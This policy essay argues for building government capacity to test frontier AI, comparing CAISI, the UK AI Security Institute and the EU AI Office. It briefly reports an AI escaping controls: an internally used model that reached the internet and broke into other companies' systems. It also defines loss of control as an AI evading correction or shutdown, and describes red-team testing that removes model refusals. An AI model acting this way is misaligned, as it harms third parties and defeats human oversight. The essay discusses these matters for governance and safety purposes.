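# State capacity as the abundance answer to governing frontier AI

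## What is state capacity, and what is there to govern in frontier AI?

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. This definition, from Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, leaves open what those goals should be. A government may have a sensible policy but lack the means to carry it out. The term began in development economics. Nicholas Bagley and David Schleicher, law professors at Michigan and Yale, write in *The state capacity crisis*, an essay for the Law of Abundance project at Johns Hopkins University, that scholars first used it to explain why some nations succeed and others fail, and that a mixed group of scholars has applied it to the United States over the past decade. State capacity now matters for artificial intelligence because several governments have set up offices to test the most capable AI models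 for dangers to the public, and those offices can do only as much as their people, powers and budgets allow.

An American broadband programme shows how a government can have the law and the money and still not deliver. In November 2021 President Biden signed a law that put $42.45 billion into BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), which pays for fast internet in places without it. *Nebraska's Vistabeam Turns on BEAD Connection* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Vistabeam connected what the company calls the programme's first customer in May 2026, four and a half years later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, says only that it was one of the first. The job only required upgrading three radios near Ogallala, Nebraska, which Vistabeam did within days of clearing environmental review.

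People disagree about what got the programme moving. NTIA credits the Trump administration's 2025 changes, which dropped the preference for fibre-optic cable and cut back the labour and environmental requirements. Route Fifty's *Feds praise BEAD’s progress, but others aren’t convinced* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, ruled those changes illegal because NTIA had not first submitted them to Congress. Fierce Network's *NTIA chief says 2 states have deployed BEAD dollars* describes a House hearing at which NTIA's head could name two states that had connected anyone. Part of the gain in speed came from accepting a different product, since both states had used fixed wireless, which the earlier rules excluded and which one Louisiana congressman called inferior to the fibre his state had planned.

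### What capacity consists of

*State Capacity and American Power* (Lewis 2026) divides state capacity into personnel, process and equipment. Inclusive Abundance's *So You're State Capacity Curious…* also lists funding, data and Congress's expertise. For a body that tests AI models, capacity consists mostly of staff, money, legal authority, information (with the working systems that carry it) and freedom to act.

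Lewis, who studies public administration at Vanderbilt University, calculates that federal spending has grown by more than 500 percent in real terms since 1960, while civilian employment has grown by 26 percent. Higher productivity explains some of the gap, and contractors, grantees and state governments account for much of the rest. Using them in place of federal staff can cost more than it saves. *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway 2024) cites research by Zachary Liscow of Yale finding that one more state transport employee per thousand residents is associated with a 26 percent lower cost per mile of highway. The correlation may arise because well-run states both staff their departments and build their roads better, but it fits the paper's argument that a government needs its own expertise even to buy well from others.

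Money counts by its flexibility as well as its amount. Pahlka describes a federal agency whose managers had almost no say over what they spent on which project, because budget processes had fixed the sums far in advance. Legal authority is what NTIA lacked, in the GAO's view, when it rewrote the broadband rules on its own, and here countries differ a good deal. British ministers can adjust the details of a law through secondary legislation, which Parliament may approve or reject but not amend. Pahlka and Greenway put the number of such changes at about 3,500 a year and see no equivalent in the United States. (American agencies do write binding rules under powers that Congress delegates to them, though by a slower route.)

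A large, busy office can still lack information. When Pahlka worked on the backlog at California's unemployment department in the summer of 2020, she found that a handful of its 5,000 people understood individual pieces of its computer systems, but nobody understood how they worked together. By then, the department had been trying to buy a replacement for eleven years.

Outsiders most easily overlook freedom to act, because an office may lack it even when a statute grants it. Pahlka's example is the federal law on information security, which offers agencies about three hundred protective measures from which a competent team should choose the relevant ones. In practice, teams have to implement all of them. Every layer of management must sign off, few of the people signing can judge which measures matter, and a compliance officer runs no risk by insisting on the full list. This can add months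 or years to a project and takes time away from testing, which would do more for security. Pahlka calls the general pattern a "cascade of rigidity", in which each level of the hierarchy turns flexible guidance from above into a stricter rule for the level below.

### The abundance agenda and its complaint

The abundance agenda is a political programme for producing more of what people need by removing bottlenecks and making government effective. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, Brink Lindsey traces the phrase to an article the journalist Derek Thompson wrote for *The Atlantic* in January 2022, before he and fellow journalist Ezra Klein published their book *Abundance* in 2025. The agenda's core concerns have been housing, energy and transport, where zoning, permits and public building costs hold back supply.

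Early versions of the abundance agenda focused on which policies to change and said less about the offices that would carry them out. The blog post *Abundance & State Capacity Are Twin Flames* illustrates this gap with housing. After a state legalises more homes, somebody still has to issue building permits and enforce the law against cities that ignore it. Pahlka's book *Recoding America* (2023) dealt with this problem of implementation. Her article *Culture eats policy* (Pahlka, 2023), partly adapted from the book, compares elected leaders to sailors whose tiller is barely connected to the rudder, because they can pass a law without government changing course.

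*Abundance* brought policy and delivery together for a mass readership. Its publisher, Simon & Schuster, quotes its thesis as "we need to build and invent more of what we need". Thompson insisted in Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that great national projects require a competent government. By March 2026, the Niskanen Center's *Building the law of abundance* was treating "the Abundance Agenda" and "the State Capacity Movement" as two names for the same thing.

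A recurring complaint in this literature is that government measures whether officials took the required steps and neglects the results. Lewis says this is because compliance is easier to measure. It is much easier to check whether the State Department filed its reports than to judge whether it strengthened democracy in the Western Balkans. In Mathematica's *Jennifer Pahlka on Government in the Digital Age*, Pahlka points to incentives, saying that officials' careers depend on following the process even when it conflicts with the outcome. Bagley calls the result the "procedure fetish": critics who doubt an agency's legitimacy demand more procedure, the procedure makes the agency less effective, and its poor results give the critics new reason for doubt. Pahlka and Greenway note that the Defense Department's main procurement framework has grown from seven pages to more than 2,000.

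The form of oversight these writers criticize is procedural review, which relies on required steps such as impact statements, public consultation and litigation. An outsider can judge it by asking whether officials followed the steps. Pahlka shows how it might go wrong with AI that the government itself uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, called for steps that sound reasonable: consultation with outside groups, studies of effects on equity, a way to appeal an AI system's decision and a right to opt out. But the Postal Service has read handwritten addresses by machine since the 1960s, and on a literal reading the order would have let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes.

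Most procedural steps exist for a reason. The American hiring rules that Pahlka and Greenway criticise go back to an 1883 law against handing out government jobs as political favours. Pahlka and Greenway want to keep that law's principles of merit and fairness but remove the procedures that have built up around them. Pahlka also says that the use of AI needs constraints. Bagley and Schleicher argue that rules inviting participation tend to favour small, well-organised groups, who can use them to block what a majority wants. From the left, Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity* objects that abundance advocates argue for a stronger state in the same terms in which they argue for freeing private business. That objection carries weight for AI, because AI companies are the businesses the state would be reviewing.

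Frontier AI fits this scheme poorly. Lindsey says that an abundance reform needs an identifiable bottleneck that holds back supply, and no such bottleneck explains why people worry about AI models. His own complaint about chatbots is closer to one about overproduction. The argument about capable government could still apply, but only if testing a dangerous technology is enough like building roads and paying benefits for the same lessons to hold.

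### What a frontier model is, and what could go wrong

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can draft a contract, answer questions about chemistry, and write and run code. The category changes as new models are released, so a law that lists particular models soon covers the wrong ones.

Companies train these models by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the numbers step by step until the network predicts and responds well. Because engineers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, as they would with ordinary software, they have to test it to learn what it can do, and it may do things nobody at the company intended.

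Catastrophic risk from AI means the risk of mass death or comparable damage. Many other harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, are serious but not catastrophic. With biological weapons, the fear is that a model could guide someone with limited training through obtaining or altering a dangerous pathogen, which now takes years of laboratory experience. With cyberattacks, the fear is that a model could find and exploit software flaws fast enough to disable hospitals, power grids or banks on a large scale. Loss of control, unlike these, needs no malicious user. It means that an AI system pursues an aim its operators did not intend and gets around their attempts to correct it or switch it off.

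A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release. Testers usually begin with expert questions, for example on handling viruses, and compare the model's answers with those of specialists. They then give it longer tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, in a sealed computing environment. In the most expensive kind of study, researchers give only some volunteers access to the model and measure how much further they get than the rest.

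Testers need to check a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities, because it may be able to do something harmful but refuse when asked. They try to trick or pressure it into complying, and they also want a version with the refusals switched off to see what it can do. A government body can do this only if the developer gives it that version and enough computing power and time. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

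### Where a government can act

During training, a government can require the developer to report large projects and to protect the weights from theft. It depends almost entirely on the developer for information at this stage, because outsiders have no product to examine. Once the model is finished, the company's staff may use it internally well before the public sees it, including to work on the software for its successor. A review that applies only to release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in that period.

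Release is the obvious point to require approval of a model. After release, users discover abilities and weaknesses that the testers missed, and a government can demand incident reports or, where the law allows, order restrictions. How far a mistaken approval can be repaired depends on how the developer released the model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the mistake is partly repairable, because the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the company published the weights, the mistake is largely beyond repair, because anyone can copy them and no authority can recall the copies.

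Three public bodies come up again and again in this work:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models from within NIST, the standards institute of the Commerce Department, which is also the department that runs the broadband programme.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models.
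- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

### Two speeds

Government was slow before AI arrived, and in some fields it has been getting slower. Pahlka and Greenway call this the pacing problem and illustrate it with the electricity grid, where new power projects now wait an average of five years for a connection, up from three in 2015 and less than two in 2008. Pahlka also cites a GAO finding that American agencies take an average of four years to make a rule by "notice and comment", the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft and takes the public's views before settling the text. She writes that an AI system will be out of date after four months, so on those figures the technology would go out of date twelve times while an agency made one rule.

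The four-month figure is Pahlka's own judgement, and she was writing about AI that agencies want to use. But the dates broadly support her. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after Biden signed the broadband law and about three and a half years before Vistabeam switched on its radios in Nebraska for the programme's first customer. Pahlka and Greenway think proposals to regulate AI have the same problem, because the technology changes faster than legislators can consider them.

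Testing a single model is a much smaller job than writing a rule, so four years is no guide to how long it should take. The slow part may be assembling people who can do it. Lewis, writing about American foreign-policy agencies after the cuts of 2025, thinks a government can restore lost procedures in a few months to a few years, but many of the benefits of rebuilding a workforce may take ten to fifteen years to appear in full. That figure probably overstates the wait for a testing body, because AI testers don't need the decades of relationships that diplomats do. Even a fifth of that time would be two or three years, during which, by Pahlka's reckoning, the technology would turn over six to nine times.

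## Why do some abundance thinkers answer AI risk with a more capable state?

Several writers in and around the abundance movement want the government to start setting up an AI testing office now and hold back most of the detailed rules until officials know more. They prefer this to writing strict rules at once, before the technology gets further ahead, or leaving the companies to govern themselves, even if the office takes two or three years to staff.

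Caleb Watney made this case in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* in July 2026, when he joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, had already set out a longer version. Its title means avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate competently if it has to. Winter and Bullock are lawyers writing about AI and don't present themselves as abundance writers, but Watney quotes them for his central point. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that do AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Watney co-founded and Coefficient Giving supported early on, so their paper and Watney's should not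 count as independent endorsements.

Put together from these works, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can predict with confidence how fast AI will advance or which dangers will come first.
2. Detailed rules written now may aim at the wrong thing, and they are hard to change afterwards.
3. Capable public institutions would be useful in almost any future.
4. Such institutions take years to build.

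The conclusion is that governments should build the institutions first.

### How uncertain is AI's course?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. They worry that AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers, so that each generation helps build the next faster than people can check it. Fist and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that it supports some parts of this worry much better than others.

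Companies are automating more of the research. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that full automation could arrive by 2028. A simple forecasting model from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of research tasks by 2032.

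It is much less clear whether automation is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks show faster progress with its recent Mythos models than with their predecessors, but Epoch AI's independent tracking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues also think that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, because computing power could run short or each new discovery could take more effort than the last.

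Watney is also unsure how fast AI will progress. He reports that researchers at the AI companies see a realistic chance of self-reinforcing progress starting within 12 to 24 months, and he lists good reasons for doubt, such as the many kinds of expertise that nobody has written down. But he adds that people had plausible reasons to expect a slowdown one, two and three years ago, and almost every relevant measure kept rising. His case for preparing is like the case for buying a fire extinguisher, and it doesn't depend on the fast forecast being right.

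The premise holds for speed but is weaker for deciding what to prevent. Officials can decide that they don't want a model helping somebody make a pandemic virus without knowing when models will outperform virologists. Watney separates disagreements about values, which no benchmark can settle, from disagreements about which future is coming. Only the second kind gives a government a reason to wait for more information.

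### Would rules written now aim at the wrong thing?

Watney's best example comes from AI safety research, where, he writes, the consensus two or three years ago was that companies should include safety papers in a model's initial training text so that it would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that companies should leave those papers out, because they describe the safeguards and so can teach a model to evade them. If a legislature had written the earlier consensus into law, companies would now be legally required to do something that many safety researchers think is dangerous.

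Winter and Bullock use California's SB 1047 as their example. The bill, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, changing the threshold would have taken another bill and probably many months.

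The DeepSeek figure leaves out whatever the company spent before that final run. More importantly, the example shows a flaw in one number, which is a smaller problem than a flaw in the whole law. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 let officials update the definition more easily, and Winter and Bullock think the legislature probably added the dollar figure to reassure start-ups that the bill would not apply to them. They would let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition as the technology changes. Giving an agency that power still requires a statute, so the example supports flexible law at least as well as it supports waiting.

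Pahlka explains why mistaken rules tend to last. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, she says that New Jersey's unemployment insurance now has 7,119 pages of active regulations, and that legislators often write detailed rules because they can't agree on a goal. One wants a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms, another wants it to hold costs down, and they settle on procedures that the agency must then follow indefinitely. She fears that the public will get used to AI only after legislatures have locked in restrictions they wrote before they understood it. She is talking about government's own use of AI, where a bad restriction mainly leads to poor service. With a frontier model, the lack of a restriction could also do serious harm.

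Winter and Bullock support some legislation now. They want reports from companies on their most capable models, protection for employees who warn the government about dangers, and independent audits once the reporting works. They argue that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed but never finalised would have been a light burden, since about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months. They want laws that give the government information soon, but would mostly put off laws that restrict what developers may build.

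### What would be useful in most futures?

Watney wants institutions to be "capable", meaning they have state capacity in the usual sense, and "wise". A wise institution knows the limits of its knowledge, can do things it has never done before, and takes responsibility for the result. He admits this may sound "a bit mushy".

His examples are more concrete. He wants an accident investigator for AI, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and a reserve of engineers who can get security clearances quickly and move between the companies and government. He also proposes an observatory that would use very large amounts of computing power to find out how far the strongest models can go on dangerous tasks, giving everyone else more time to prepare. He sees essentially no downside to a well-run CAISI, and cites a cost of about $84 million a year for it.

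Fist and colleagues turn the idea of "useful in most futures" into a test for individual policies. They say that a measure to prepare for automated AI research should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
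- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Three of the paper's 23 recommendations concern state capacity. Congress should fund CAISI properly and give it a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. The White House should make CAISI the central source of AI expertise, so that its test results reach the agencies responsible for disease, cybersecurity and finance. Intelligence agencies should follow AI development abroad more closely and help American companies protect themselves from spies.

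Fist and colleagues consider CAISI's independence and way of working more important than its size. They would place its staff inside the AI companies to learn about major research projects and models that only employees can use. They would also let it sign contracts with those companies, for instance to subsidise computing power for their safety teams. These powers are hard to reconcile with the last of the five criteria, because an office that pays companies, works in their buildings and reports on how dangerous their models are has conflicts of interest. It would need rules to manage them.

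Winter and Bullock call for the most spending. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. A measure is worth funding if its benefit multiplied by its probability of success exceeds its cost, so at 5 percent the benefit only has to be more than twenty times the cost.

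That calculation assumes that the measure can't make things worse. If the measure also has a probability *q* of causing a harm *H*, *pB* has to exceed *C* + *qH*. The stakes that make the budget look trivial also make *H* large, because officials who misused control over such a technology could do damage on the same scale. Winter and Bullock accept much of this, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They judge that testing, hiring and better security would help a government protect its citizens more than threaten them. The case for heavy spending depends far more on that judgement than on the exact budget.

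Watney's case for useful institutions also explains why he runs two programmes at Coefficient Giving. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announces his appointment to lead its work on American AI policy and its $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, which covers areas including housing, energy, clinical trials and state capacity. Watney thinks that good outcomes in these fields go together. He expects that a government that can respond quickly when AI exposes a weakness in biological or computer security is also more likely to have a drug regulator that speeds up trials of AI-designed medicines.

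He also has political reasons. A coalition for AI safety may last longer if it also offers people visible benefits, and contacts made in one policy area prove useful in another. AI will also move the bottlenecks that abundance writers care about. If models produce many more plausible drugs, slow and expensive clinical trials will hold back more of them.

Watney offers no data for the claim that good outcomes go together. The claim is plausible for hiring, budgets and computer systems, which every agency needs, but less obvious for the decisions agencies make. An abundance reformer at the drug regulator mostly wants to approve good products faster, whereas an AI tester must be ready to recommend delaying a product everyone is waiting for.

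### Why build before the crisis?

Watney expects AI policy to follow what political scientists call "punctuated equilibrium", in which policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security, and much of America's biosecurity law dates from the months after the anthrax letters. For AI, the trigger might be a major cyberattack, proof that a company's internal system has been working against its operators, or something nobody has thought of. Legislators will then use whatever is available, so he wants tested proposals, draft legal text and people who understand both to be ready by then.

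In a panel discussion for the policymaking interview series Statecraft, recorded in the last months of the Biden presidency, Pahlka describes what happened without such preparation. The pandemic overwhelmed state unemployment offices in full public view, yet almost none changed how they worked. She says reformers had no worked-out alternative to offer, and the states gave more money to the contractors who had built the failing systems.

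Watney notes that the United States created NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which complicates the claim that institutions take years to build. But NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics agency that had existed for more than forty years, so its quick start doesn't show that a government can wait for a shock before it begins building. A new AI regulator could do the same only if something like CAISI already existed.

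The title of Watney's essay comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann rejected grand solutions and trusted in a long run of small, correct decisions. Governments did eventually set up nuclear inspections, treaties and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. But they took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Watney says that on at least two occasions avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. He thinks governments will have far less time with AI than the quarter-century they took to build those safeguards, and he wants to compress a decade of trial and error into a few years. One way would be to charter two or three organisations to pursue the same mission by different methods.

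### Abundance without the state-building

Many people who like the abundance agenda accept none of this. In *Varieties of Abundance*, Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, says that supporters of every version of abundance want to escape artificial scarcity, weaken established interests that block newcomers, and restore government's ability to do complicated things. But they disagree about what they want more of and who should provide it.

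Teles divides abundance thinkers into six groups. "Red Plenty" wants large public projects and strong unions. "Cascadian Abundance" wants a very fast move to clean energy and dense cities. "Liberal Abundance", which includes Klein and Thompson's book, wants to repair liberal government, and a neighbouring group combines abundance with moderate positions on crime and immigration. "Abundance Dynamism" comes out of libertarianism and favours private innovation and a small but competent state. "Dark Abundance" draws on the parts of the Trump coalition closest to the technology industry. It would rather replace existing institutions than reform them, and it treats AI leadership as a tool of American power. The groups share a commitment to state capacity, but that can mean more civil servants or fewer. Teles expects open conflict between people who want to push AI forward and people who would put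 physical technology first and restrain parts of the digital economy.

*Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank, accepts the half of the programme that removes obstacles. It welcomes "shot clocks", which are deadlines for permits and other government approvals, and laws that expire unless Congress renews them. It would also replace precautionary rules with liability, so that companies could act freely but would pay for any harm they caused. It disagrees with the book about building up the state. Its objection comes from public choice theory, which treats officials and lobbyists as people who pursue their own interests. On that view, a stronger agency is more valuable to any interest group that captures it, so reformers should limit officials' discretion.

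Liability works well when a court can identify who caused a harm and the company can afford to pay for it. An AI-assisted pandemic could fail both conditions, and compensation wouldn't help the people who died. Winter and Bullock also want better liability law, but as one incentive among several. An agency with too few competent staff can meet the deadlines only by approving or refusing applications it hasn't properly examined. For AI models, then, the deadlines that AEI welcomes depend on the state capacity it rejects.

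Some staff at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, want lighter AI rules. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote to the Trump administration in their own names in March 2025. They asked for a single national regime that would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led", and for federal law to override restrictive state laws. They wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI because, they argued, a general-purpose model poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody applies it. They also wanted the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to drop "Safety" from its name, return to NIST's general structure and leave controversial policy decisions to elected officials.

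Events since then have made the claim about uses harder to defend. Fist and colleagues describe a recent incident in which a model that OpenAI was using internally reached the open internet and broke into other companies' systems. No customer had used the model, so a regulator who looked only at commercial uses would have had no reason to watch for the incident. California's and New York's transparency laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose it.

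The two deregulatory programmes also conflict with each other. AEI relies on liability instead of rules, whereas Chilson and Smith propose a law that could shield developers from liability when other people use their models to cause harm. Chilson and Smith suggested that federal agencies specify when a state's AI laws would cost it money from programmes such as BEAD, and AEI later criticised the Trump administration for threatening to attach conditions about AI regulation to BEAD's broadband funding. Chilson and Smith also call for "muscular executive action", including a White House office to weigh the costs and benefits of every proposed AI rule and a shared scheme for companies to test products under relaxed regulations. These proposals also require state capacity, though Chilson and Smith would use it mainly to speed up AI.

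### Capacity from left and right

People who want a stronger state disagree about how to get one. Pahlka approaches the question from the left, and Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation whose writing Teles cites in describing Dark Abundance, from the right. On the Statecraft panel they agreed on a good deal, including that nobody can run a government properly without the power to fire people.

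Hammond thinks the problems are worse than most reformers admit and that small fixes won't solve them. He pointed to the Endless Frontier Act, which began as a plan for a separate $100 billion technology programme at the National Science Foundation. After universities and former officials objected, he said, Congress reduced it to a modest increase in existing science funding. He often favours starting a new organisation alongside the broken one and letting it take over. He thinks AI makes this more urgent. If it raised the number of new drugs from 50 a year to 500,000, giving the drug regulator's staff AI assistants would not be nearly enough. He can imagine AI systems doing most of the civil service's work.

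Pahlka accepted that starting over is sometimes right but warned that it gets "very bloody" without careful management. She opposed Schedule F, a plan to make some career officials easier to replace, because it would create no real accountability system and would threaten their freedom to report scientific findings. She also thought agencies were trying to hire AI experts too early. They first need managers who are responsible for a whole service and understand how it works, because otherwise nobody can say what the experts should do.

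Asked for a hopeful sign, Hammond named Elon Musk's government efficiency commission, and Pahlka named the tax agency's free online filing service.

On AI testing, they disagree about whether to strengthen CAISI where it is or build something new. Watney is open to both, and asks whether philanthropists could set up technical bodies outside government and attach them to it later. In either case, testers need the freedom to report unwelcome findings, because officials who can lose their jobs over a test result have a reason to soften it. Pahlka thinks a deeper obstacle is that each party wants to deny the other a government that works. Watney likewise warns that an institution that belongs to one party may not survive the next election.

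### Does building capacity only postpone the choice?

A testing body can report that a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but somebody still has to decide whether the company may release the model. The call to "build capacity" attracts wide support partly because it leaves that decision open. When Bullock (2026) summarised the essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, a reader replied there that the harder problem was deciding when to exercise the option.

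Waiting can also remove options. Winter and Bullock want better security at AI companies because a government can't control how anyone uses a model once a foreign power has stolen its weights. The same reasoning applies when a company chooses to publish a dangerous model's weights. Wanting to keep options open is therefore a reason to restrict some irreversible steps early, even while most other rules wait.

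Part of the reply is political. Winter and Bullock say that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe, so people who favour one lose nothing by supporting better preparation in the meantime. They concede that preparation may stop being enough, and that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They don't specify what evidence would show that those conditions had been met.

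A better answer is an "if-then" rule, in which a government decides in advance that certain safeguards or limits will follow if a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on such a rule, because anyone who thinks AI will never reach the threshold should expect the rule never to take effect. The rule settles part of the choice early and leaves testers, whom capacity-building is supposed to provide, to measure whether a model has reached the threshold.

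In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their paper, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask CAISI to draw up guidelines of this kind for automated research. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk and specify how much human oversight the work needs. They would also include plans for moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest projects to safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. But crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of such a move, and would not require a company to stop. CAISI has yet to write the thresholds.

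## How much capacity do government AI testing bodies have?

To write such thresholds and check models against them, CAISI would need skilled staff, computers and access to the companies' models. It has some of the strongest technical people in Washington but very little money. The UK AI Security Institute appears to have several times its budget, and the EU AI Office has legal powers the other two lack.

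Britain set up the first of these bodies, a frontier AI taskforce with £100 million to spend, in 2023. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the summit. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, and that officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. Both institutes began as groups of testers with no power over the companies. The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce an existing law, the AI Act, and the office had to recruit testers to do so.

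| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed | Somewhere near $90 million, judging by published ratios | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | About 140 planned in 2024, in all roles |
| Computing power | Outside experts have proposed a secure cluster | Priority access to a national supercomputer | May appoint outside experts to run tests |
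| Access to unreleased models | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | No general right to test before release |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, seek restrictions and impose fines |
| Influence on decisions | Marginal in the main federal decisions of 2026 | Close ties to the prime minister's office and the cyber agency | The Commission makes enforcement decisions itself |

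### CAISI's money and access

Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that. The other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies replace old computer systems.

Federal Budget IQ quotes the fiscal 2026 budget agreement, in which Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million on CAISI, which therefore has no guaranteed minimum. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, while developers released several generations of models.

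CAISI may have to repay the full loan, which equals a year's appropriation. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that since May 2025 the agency that runs the fund has prioritized full repayment, though it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and IT projects. CAISI also can't count on borrowing again, because Congress gave the entire fund only $5 million in new money for 2026.

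CAISI can test unreleased models because developers agree to give it access, and it gives them feedback from the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements too. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test models with published weights, such as DeepSeek's. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a lot for an office of its size, but the count is a poor measure of depth, because a few days of testing a released model would count the same as several weeks of testing an unreleased one.

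No law requires developers to take part in CAISI's testing or act on its findings. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the testing continues.

The halt in publication matters more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, because publishing is one of the few ways an office without legal powers can put pressure on a company. Customers and legislators may react to a bad result even if the company doesn't. Outside researchers also need the reports to judge whether the tests are any good. A detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help an attacker, but CAISI could publish its reports without the dangerous details.

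Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the government's main decisions about frontier models this year, including the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The White House also removed a new CAISI director after four days. CAISI may have more to do in future. The White House issued an executive order in early June asking developers for early access to their models, and it is working on voluntary standards for AI models, in which CAISI will reportedly have a "crucial" role.

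### Is the British institute really six times as large?

Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's budget is $15 million, so the British budget would be slightly below $90 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that uses figures from mid-2025, put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of UK AISI's. CAISI then had $10 million a year, which implies a similar British budget of about $100 million.

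The two ratios differ mainly because CAISI has borrowed money since then. A British budget of $90 million would still be about nine times the $10 million that Congress appropriated. Neither ratio can replace the institute's accounts. The memo lists £100 million for UK AISI, but that was its initial funding, not a yearly budget. If the one-tenth comparison uses that figure, it may exaggerate the gap.

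If Transformer's two ratios are both right, the British institute spends up to twice as much per employee as CAISI. The extra money could go to pay, research grants or computing. The ratio of total staff also doesn't show how many people at each body can test a model. The British government promised the institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a public research supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 specialised AI chips.

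The public has much better evidence of what UK AISI's testers can do than of what CAISI's can. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the reports leave out, since the companies decide what to include and CAISI may have given its feedback in confidence.

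The institute is also better connected. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its results inform the work of British regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. An American office could copy some of this, but according to Transformer it probably couldn't copy all of it, because the two governments work differently.

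Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers. It also faces a problem that CAISI doesn't, because most of the companies whose models it tests are foreign, specifically American. A British law compelling them to cooperate would be hard to enforce for models they hadn't released in Britain. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, which could make up for some of CAISI's shortages, but the US government would then be relying on a British institute to examine American products.

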